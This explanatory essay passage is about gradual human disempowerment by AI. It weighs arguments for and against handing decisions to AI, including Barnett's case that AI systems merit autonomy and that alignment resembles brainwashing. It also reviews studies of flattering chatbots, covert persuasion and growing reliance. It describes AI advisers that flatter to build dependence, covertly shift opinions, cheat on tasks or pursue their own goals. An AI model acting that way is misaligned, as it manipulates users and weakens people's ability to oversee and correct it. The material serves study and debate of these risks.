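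Customers start to think it is acceptable for an AI system to pursue its own interests some of the time, and that it isn't their place to judge if it wants to make paperclips. They care less about what will happen in 20 years. Successionism, the belief that AI should take humanity's place, becomes popular. Most people prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and they see warnings from the remaining sceptics as attacks on their status. The sceptics lose influence because they start fewer AI companies, and those who do start one tend to adopt beliefs that make their work feel sensible.

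AI companies respond to this demand by making their products more flattering and subtly addictive. They spend less on finding out what people are losing, because the answers would make the companies look bad. Governments tell themselves that they must deploy AI to compete. Hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree to stop, and they have little selfish reason to, because they are not going to die. Countries also can't easily verify each other's AI systems, because one country's AI would have to inspect another's training data and code, and the inspected country fears that the inspector would pass on its secrets. Eventually, people can compete only by using superintelligent systems that devote more than 99% of their efforts to their own goals.

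Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. He expected fewer people to hold power than in the story, which would make agreement easier. He also noted that radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and assumed that people in this future would live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave work and become isolated.

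He then tried to tell the story with alignment solved, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but sell systems that flatter customers and their political factions. To avoid admitting this, the companies also deceive themselves, until even their owners and employees have no truthful system to warn them. A few people who care about the truth could still give their money to AI systems that share their values. But they might own less than 1% of the world's wealth, and if people voted on what to do with the rest of the universe, this minority would lose.

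Davidson still doubted that this was a large risk. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check their answers, and that honesty may carry over to other questions. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could run a truthful system internally while selling the flattering one. But if only a few companies did that, their leaders would understand what was happening much better than their customers did, and could use that advantage to increase their power.

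## The view that handing decisions to AI can be good

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming throughout that giving decisions to AI is bad. He thinks that if the AI systems are aligned, a handover could be a very good outcome and refusing one could be a grave mistake.

### The argument from competence

Davidson describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do much better on every count. For example, a health minister might fund a cancer centre in her own constituency instead of a vaccine programme that would save ten times as many lives elsewhere, partly to win votes and partly because she has misread the statistics. An AI system that acted in the interests of all her citizens and read the statistics correctly would choose the vaccines, so more people die if she insists on deciding for herself.

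Kulveit and colleagues worried about politicians asking AI systems what laws to pass. Davidson replied that this seems good if the systems are well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues also warned that governments might come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that would be a reasonable view, and compares human rule to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He expects that people will eventually make almost none of the decisions, and cares more about whether the decisions are good for people or match what they would have wanted.

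People can keep their influence even when they delegate this much. If the legislator's drafting system serves whoever holds her seat, a successor with different convictions would get a different bill. The legislator therefore still affects the bill, perhaps more than when she drafted clumsily by herself. But if the system gives every legislator the bill it rates best for the country, her convictions no longer affect the bill, however good it is. Davidson's argument is easier to accept for the first kind of system, because the second has to decide how much tenants' rents should count against homeowners' savings, and greater intelligence may not settle that.

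The comparison with a child has a weakness too. Parents make the big decisions for a ten-year-old only until she can make them herself, and a court can take her away from parents who do it badly. Humanity might never outgrow an AI guardian, and no court would have authority over one.

Davidson acknowledges that his case also depends on alignment. He wants strong evidence of "deep alignment" before delegating, and he agrees that being well aligned means more than not trying to kill everyone. Several leading systems still cheat on ordinary tasks, so they don't meet that standard. His argument therefore supports delegating to systems that developers may one day build, but gives little reason to delegate as much to today's systems.

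### Decisions people can take back

A city that can cancel its patrol software can try it for a year and compare the results with the year before. A permanent handover can't be tested this way, so the people who make it have to be right about the system's values beforehand, and everyone who lives afterwards depends on their being right.

AI systems could be wrong even if their engineers did their job perfectly. If engineers in 1800 had built a system that faithfully pursued the values of Britain's voters, who were nearly all men of property, it might have protected colonial slavery indefinitely. Later generations abolished slavery because people could still argue, organise and rebel. Today's values probably contain errors that people in 2200 would find as shocking as slavery seems now, and a system that had learned those values would pass any test people today could write. A wiser system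 might correct the errors itself, but if a correction was a new mistake, people who could no longer overrule the system could not stop it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much permanence matters. Suppose handing decisions to an AI system would determine how the next 10,000 years go, the system has a 5% chance of a flaw that would make all those years worthless, and ten more years of testing would reduce that chance to 4%. Handing over now gives an expected 9,500 good years. Waiting gives 96% of the remaining 9,990 years, or about 9,590, even if the ten years of human rule are worth nothing. So waiting is better, even though testing reduces the risk by only one percentage point.

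If people could spot the flaw and take back control within five years, they should instead hand over decisions at once and keep watching the system. A 5% chance of five bad years means an average loss of a quarter of a year. If human decisions are half as good as the system's, waiting ten years means losing the equivalent of five years.

Davidson's side can reasonably reply to the first calculation that people can make permanent mistakes too. If humans left in charge had a 1% chance of ruining civilisation during those ten years, the advantage of waiting would disappear. Anyone who thinks nuclear war or engineered disease is that likely has a reason to hand over sooner, if AI would reduce those dangers. But people could also use AI systems to prevent wars and epidemics without giving up the power to dismiss those systems. Anyone arguing for a permanent handover therefore has to show that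 keeping this power does harm, for instance because foolish leaders would use it. A reversible handover could also become permanent without anyone choosing that, as human skills and alternatives to AI disappear.

### A peaceful decline

Davidson judges a handover by what it does for people. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wants the interests of the AI systems considered as well. He said so to Kulveit and colleagues on 30 January 2025, the day they posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, one that gives no special weight to one's own group. He had made the case three weeks earlier in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), which separates peaceful disempowerment from the violent kind. In the peaceful kind, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making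 shrinks, perhaps to a very low level, but people keep their rights and may grow richer. Barnett excludes any future in which AI systems impoverish people or make the planet uninhabitable, so he is not defending human extinction.

Duvenaud uses the decline of the landed aristocracy as a warning, but Barnett finds it hopeful. Many aristocrats prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Most other people gained too, and they count for at least as much as aristocrats. Barnett thinks that this time humans could be in the position of the aristocrats, and AI systems in that of the rest of the population.

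This argument works only if the interests of AI systems matter. Barnett's premises in *A reflection on the posts I have written* are that future AI systems will quite likely matter morally, and that people should not discriminate against them for being made of silicon or for coming from machine learning instead of natural selection. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. He notes that people let a child grow up, become powerful and pursue goals her parents dislike, and asks why they should deny this to an equally sophisticated AI system.

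Barnett also asks readers to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. If she develops a wish of her own, even a harmless one like collecting paperclips, they have her brainwashed or replaced. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks much of alignment research proposes the same treatment for AI. The comparison is powerful if a system already has wishes that its developers would override, but weaker if nobody has built the system yet, because choosing what it will want overrides no one. Some people would still object to designing a system to be content as a servant.

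One common reply is that children grow up to value worthwhile things, while AI systems might fill the universe with something pointless. Barnett expects advanced systems to have rich and varied preferences. He may be right, but he offers this mainly as a judgement about what intelligent agents are likely to be like, as he does his view that they may well be conscious. If he is wrong about both, humanity would have given up its position without benefiting anyone.

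Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, asked how the new population would get rich. Industrial workers and entrepreneurs gained on the aristocracy by earning money, but Finnveden, like Davidson, expected AI systems to earn no more than their upkeep. He also thought people would prefer to employ systems that served them. Barnett answered that systems with their own goals could still arise, for example because developers try to give a system precise goals and narrowly fail. This doesn't explain as well how such systems would earn more than their upkeep.

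In a comment on the paper, Barnett argued that the law could protect people from much more powerful AI systems, because it already protects individuals, each of whom is hopelessly weaker than the rest of society. Another commenter doubted that such laws would bind superintelligent systems, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. The laws that protect individuals also protect nearly everybody else, and most of the people who enforce them need that protection themselves. AI systems might need laws among themselves without needing to include humans.

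Barnett recommends granting freedoms cautiously and step by step, because people have far less experience with AI systems than with children. He also argues that systems with a lawful way to pursue their goals would have less reason to rebel. But his principle makes the steps hard to undo. A city may cancel a piece of software, but if the software is a person with rights, cancelling it or taking away its freedom would be a serious wrong. A handover to beings who matter morally could therefore become irreversible for ethical reasons, even if people could still shut the systems down.

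### A kind master

Even the minister who gets better decisions from AI might feel that she had lost something, partly because people value influence for its own sake. Residents may care more about a park they designed themselves than about a better one designed for them. But few people want a vote on sewer valves, and someone who values self-government can still ask how many lives it is worth. If human control of hospitals caused a thousand extra deaths a year, most patients would probably give up some of that control.

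The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an objection that doesn't depend on people enjoying making decisions. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if that power is never used. He calls freedom from such power non-domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. In a later book, Pettit used the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and allows her nearly everything, though law and custom let him forbid it.

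A benevolent AI ruler would put everyone in Nora's position, and better alignment would make the ruler kinder without making people less dependent on its kindness. Pettit thinks laws can interfere with people without dominating them, provided those people share control over the laws. Delegating decisions to AI could therefore be acceptable to him if citizens could contest and revoke the delegation. On this view, the ability to take decisions back matters morally in itself, as well as for correcting errors. His idea doesn't fit some gradual scenarios well, such as Alexander's economy of automated companies, where people would lose their influence even though nobody rules them.

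The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo raises the question of consent in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. By her reading, Scott Alexander now favours a version in which a godlike AI chooses humanity's direction once people have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Teslo doubts they could ever establish that, and adds that even if they could, a few thousand people in California would have made the judgement on behalf of eight billion.

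### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments reached the heads of the leading AI companies in autumn 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

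A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated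 human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed the first and thought the second often desirable, though he would slow or stop some automation to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors without human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

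Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his other public statements and called Mills's framing uncharitable at best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks show that he is willing to delegate a great deal, but not that he wants AI to rule, and the views of unnamed employees are weak evidence of his own.

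His distinction is more useful for a single decision than for a long series of them. Each bill the legislator hands over is a task with a beginning and an end, but an assembly that hands over every bill has let AI govern. AI systems that distribute an economy's resources are arguably governing already. It probably matters more whether people can still refuse the next bill than whether each bill counts as a task.

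OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took the firmest public position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The post does not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

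This is compatible with handing over a vast number of tasks, so Altman and Amodei may differ less than their companies' rivalry suggests. Amodei thought so. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mowshowitz is harsher about all the companies. He thinks their leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman and Brockman's promise never to build it matters most, and outsiders can't test that promise until keeping it requires a sacrifice.

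### Facts and values

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether developers can verify a system's values, whether AI would decide better than people with AI advisers, whether the law would keep protecting humans who had little power, whether people could take back decisions they had handed over, and what Anthropic's employees believe. AI consciousness is harder to settle, because researchers would first have to agree on what would count as evidence.

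If everybody knew that a system was aligned, wiser than any human and certain to stay that way, Davidson's argument would favour handing decisions to it. A follower of Pettit would still refuse unless people could revoke the arrangement, and Teslo would still ask who had consented. Barnett would want to know what the system was owed, so its loyalty to humans would not settle the matter for him. These disagreements are about values, and once people agree on the odds, the choice between saving lives now and keeping the power to correct mistakes later is too.

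Someone can accept Davidson's argument for handing decisions to AI in the case of the vaccine budget but reject it for the constitution, because a vaccine budget comes up for renewal every year and the minister can compare the number of deaths.

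## Do people come to follow AI advice?

A health minister may have the power to cancel an AI system's vaccine plan every year, but she controls the plan only as long as she would notice a bad one. After ten good years, she may sign the next plan without reading it. Whether people gradually end up in this position depends on their reliance, the share of their behaviour that follows AI advice. If reliance rises far enough, the right to refuse advice makes little practical difference.

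### How reliance could build up

People are free to ignore an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this freedom may protect them in a single exchange but not over a long relationship. His example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she follows every direction it gives and could not work out the route alone.

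In each round of Oberman's model, a person either acts on the advice or does what she would have done anyway. Reliance is the probability that she acts on the advice, and it changes from one round to the next:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + c × (1 − reliance)

Here c is how strongly advice builds reliance, and d is how fast reliance fades. The first part of the equation is the old reliance that remains after the round, and the second is new reliance, which shrinks as the person has less independence left to lose.

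Suppose a legislator starts out ignoring her drafting system, so her reliance is 0, and that reliance builds at a rate c of 0.10 and fades at a rate d of 0.02. After one round, she follows the system 10% of the time. After two, her reliance is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.19. It reaches about 0.60 after 10 rounds and 0.77 after 20, but never passes a limit of about 0.83, where she would lose as much reliance in each round as she gained. The limit is c / (c + d), so if reliance faded as fast as it built up, it would stay below 0.50.

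She could also recover. If the system stopped building reliance after round 20, her reliance would halve in about 34 rounds, but only to a level she had first reached by round five. The numbers are invented, and Oberman calls the equation a caricature. The equation is useful mainly because it separates how fast people start following advice from how fast they stop, and researchers could measure both.

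### Why longer relationships give an adviser more reason to build reliance

In Oberman's model, an AI adviser chooses its answers to get as much approval from the user as it can. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes her rely on it more, for instance by flattering her. He assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. Flattery then lowers the adviser's approval somewhat now but raises it a little in every later round.

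In his example, a flattering answer lowers approval by 0.1 units in the round when it is given. It also adds 0.01 to the user's reliance, which raises approval by 0.01 in each later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. Reliance starts at zero in every session and does not fade during it. If a session has 15 rounds, flattery in the first round raises approval in the other 14 by a total of about 0.097 after this discounting. That is less than the initial loss, so the adviser answers the questions without flattery. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, which makes flattery worthwhile.

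The adviser's goal is the same in both cases. A developer who tested it only in short conversations would see a helpful system, and might then release it with a long memory that made different behavior serve that goal better. The exact threshold doesn't generalize, because flattery that sacrificed less approval at first would become worthwhile sooner. Real chatbots would also have to learn to give up approval now for approval later, and might not if their training scored one answer at a time.

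### Which safeguards would help

A one-off safety check before release does not help in this model. Users may ignore most of the advice at the time of the check, so no single answer can do much harm, but their reliance then grows through a series of answers that would each have passed.

A permanent limit on reliance works better if the conversation cannot change it. For example, a legislature might require members to write four bills in ten without the AI adviser. This would limit how much a member could depend on the adviser to get what she wants, but the adviser would still have an incentive to increase her reliance up to the limit. Short sessions with a reset in between can remove that incentive, though a trusting user could still follow bad advice within a session. Neither safeguard reverses what people have already done on the adviser's recommendation.

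A limit would block good advice along with bad, and a reset would make an assistant less useful by erasing what it has stored about its user. Resets may also be harder to achieve than the example implies, because the user will still remember that the chatbot was helpful last week. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a limit will be using AI too, so they might loosen it.

In his model, even a kind adviser reduces what a person can guarantee for herself, because she could not resist the adviser if it stopped being kind. He links this to Pettit's idea of non-domination.

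The model leaves out people who use advice as an input to their own reasoning. For example, a driver told to leave the motorway may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want, and any loss of skill from disuse, which neither limits nor resets would prevent. He uses one number for all reliance, although someone may trust a chatbot about recipes but not about medicine. Because c cannot be negative, terrible advice cannot drive users away in the model, though it may drive away real users.

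### How readily people follow advice

Many people already ask AI for advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users do so regularly. The figure doesn't measure how many of them take the advice, or whether they also ask their friends.

Luettgau and colleagues had a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed advice slightly more often if the chatbot had personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%). Even when an AI grader had rated the advice as high-stakes, more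 than 60% followed it. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

These rates are high, but they are self-reported, and the control group's figure suggests that many people will say they followed some suggestion or other. All the advice came from a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people defer to AI more than they would to a sensible friend. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when the researchers attributed it to AI.

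Oberman's equation depends on what happens with repeated use. The closest test is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Their willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, a small change. (A standard deviation measures how much a group varies, and researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.) Participants also grew to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent. Since every group used a chatbot, some of the rise might reflect people getting used to the study.

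Akbulut and colleagues found that in the first session, people took less advice from the two chatbots instructed to personalise their answers than from the one without such instructions, perhaps because the personalisation seemed presumptuous. The researchers had expected that a chatbot which knew its user might have more influence. After five days, people felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The researchers suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

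Flattery seems to have a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using none. The flattering chatbot narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask AI and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than with the neutral chatbot. This effect appeared early and lasted through the three weeks, mainly because people felt understood.

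*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that, over three weeks, people with a flattering chatbot increasingly used it to answer subjective questions about their own lives. But this trend did not differ significantly from those with less flattering chatbots. Together, these results fit a weak version of Oberman's equation, in which reliance grows a little over days or weeks. They cannot show whether reliance would level off at 20% or 80%.

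### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what people do when researchers assign them a topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had written *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

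They used AI models to rate each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". In reality distortion, the chatbot may lead someone to believe something false, for example by agreeing that his colleagues are secretly watching him. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the chatbot make a moral judgement for her, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. In action distortion, the user relies on the chatbot for an action that ought to express her own values, for example by ending a relationship with a message it wrote, copied word for word.

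Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%, which would still amount to 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains her illness to her but may use that power well. The woman who sent the chatbot's message may have said exactly what she meant. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for users who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, signs of action distortion in 0.018%, and no signs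 of value judgement distortion. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot came back to say "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and continued to believe them.

The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because the classifier may mark ordinary conversations as severe. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion it found.

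To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. New versions of Claude had come out shortly before, but the increase continued for months, so the releases alone cannot explain it. A shift towards personal topics alone cannot explain it either, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

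Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when they regretted a message. Similarly, in a March 2026 study in *Science*, people who discussed personal conflicts with an overly agreeable chatbot became surer that they were right and less empathetic, yet still preferred it (Stanford, 2026).

In Oberman's argument, an AI adviser has to give up some approval to build reliance, and short sessions protect the user because the adviser has no time to earn that approval back. If users like flattering answers immediately, the adviser gives up nothing, and short sessions no longer remove its reason to flatter. Training on user ratings could then encourage reliance without any planning by the AI system.

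However, developers can avoid training AI to give users everything they like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

### Political persuasion

Political opinions are easier to study than reliance, because researchers can ask people about them before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most persuasive version of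 GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, so the models did not persuade mainly by exploiting personal weaknesses. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Extra training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o, so the largest companies would not be the only ones with persuasive models.

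People in these experiments talked about politics because researchers asked them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without such a request. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

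Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about paying everybody $1,500 a month as a vote, the open conversation moved the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly.

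The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the British experiments, it would still be about 0.14, roughly four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

Velez and colleagues also surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. Users whose chatbot had a hidden agenda rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Oberman's equation cannot represent this because it has no way for advice to drive people away. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might be more persuasive in each conversation but lose more users.

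The experiment does not rule out stronger covert influence, because the researchers gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just telling it to. In an earlier part of the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot is therefore most likely to influence users when they raise the subject themselves. According to Anthropic figures that the researchers cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Influence in so few conversations could still matter in a close election.

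### Writing and searching with AI

Influence is harder to notice when software finishes a person's own sentences than when a chatbot answers her questions about politics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The opinions they expressed moved towards that side, both in the text and in a survey afterwards. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased.

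The study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered topics including the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the effect at about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. This is about the same as the effect of the single open conversation in the American experiment. However, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, so the result shows what a biased assistant could do, not how biased ordinary assistants are.

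An AI assistant can influence people even if they accept only ideas they agree with. Suppose a student has to write about school exams and knows three good arguments for them and three against. Her assistant suggests only arguments in favour. She rejects one as silly and uses two she finds convincing, so her essay ends up supporting exams. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people working this way with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study could not establish that this changed people's opinions, but it offers a plausible explanation of how it might.

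Search engines make a similar selection when they put an AI summary above the results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary had attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

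These effects could add up because so many people use the same few tools. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, including in politics, law and universities. If their assistants leaned in different directions, many of the effects would cancel out. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the effects would cancel completely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could change which ideas survive in a culture. A small lean would be enough to do this if the assistants shared it and it persisted for years.

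A change in a whole population's language would be harder to interpret than these experiments. If newspaper columns and school essays across a country began to use the same phrases, this would be good evidence that people were writing with AI, or copying others who did, but not that they had changed their minds. Researchers would need to compare people's opinions as well as their wording, and to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same years.

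### Checking and skill

People who follow good advice lose little if they can still recognise bad advice, but one experiment suggests that they soon check less. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos over three rounds and could either watch the relevant part or ask an AI assistant. By the last round, the number who asked the assistant without watching had risen by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

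Some people became more careful when the assistant began to deceive them, but most still did not check its answers. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video in 15.7% of cases, up from 7.9%.

Telling people to be careful with AI advice may not be enough. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the research centre TRR 318 at Paderborn University in Germany, describes an experiment in which psychologists told some participants to question every piece of AI advice. The instruction hardly changed how much they used the advice, even though some of it was wrong. An obvious error seems to make at least some people more suspicious, but a general warning gives them nothing specific to look for.

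People who stop checking AI advice can start again later, unless they have lost the skill to do so. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that the studies it reviews of repeated AI use track whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason well without it. For example, a doctor who follows an excellent diagnostic system every time is relying on it appropriately, but may be losing the ability to tell when it is wrong. AI use does not have to weaken a skill, however. The paper also cites research on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback.

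Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a direct measure. Researchers would regularly test people without AI and divide the change in their scores by the time between tests. A doctor whose unaided score fell from 80 to 74 in two years would be losing three points a year, even if her patients did better than ever with the system's help. Di Santi and Florida tested the measure only in a computer simulation. They also cite experiments in which people picked up a bias from AI recommendations and repeated it later when judging alone, so an unaided test might reveal mistakes learned from the AI as well as lost skill.

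People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. A legislator loses little if she forgets how to number clauses, but if she can no longer tell which clause will raise rents, she has lost the ability she needs to overrule her software.

### Would people reject the influence?

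The experiments and the conversation records both show that people often accept what AI tells them and tend to like chatbots that agree with them. The experiments also show that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing the cause. The evidence that this influence builds steadily over time is weaker. People became slightly more willing to take advice over five days, but the effect of hidden political persuasion did not clearly grow over eight weeks.

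None of this is necessarily bad. Parents, teachers and books influence people too, and someone who changes her mind because a chatbot told her something true and important would presumably be glad. Influence is more troubling when it lasts and she would reject it if she understood how it came about.

The political experiments provide the best evidence that influence can last, at least for a month. Some of the people who were persuaded in them had heard false claims, and would probably object if they found out. Others may have heard good arguments for the first time, and surveying people's opinions a month later cannot show which group they belong to.

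The Claude conversations contain the clearest cases of rejection. Some users regretted an AI-written message as soon as they had sent it, so the influence wore off quickly, even if the damage to a relationship did not. The users who kept believing in conspiracies against them are closer to the troubling case, but they had not rejected the belief. Researchers who saw only one conversation also could not know what these users thought a year later or what they would have believed without Claude.

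There is a little evidence that people's preferences change when they think about their own development. *LLMs as Oracles* asked people to choose between a model's original answers and those of a retrained version. People preferred the original answers when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's answers more often, but not significantly more than half the time.

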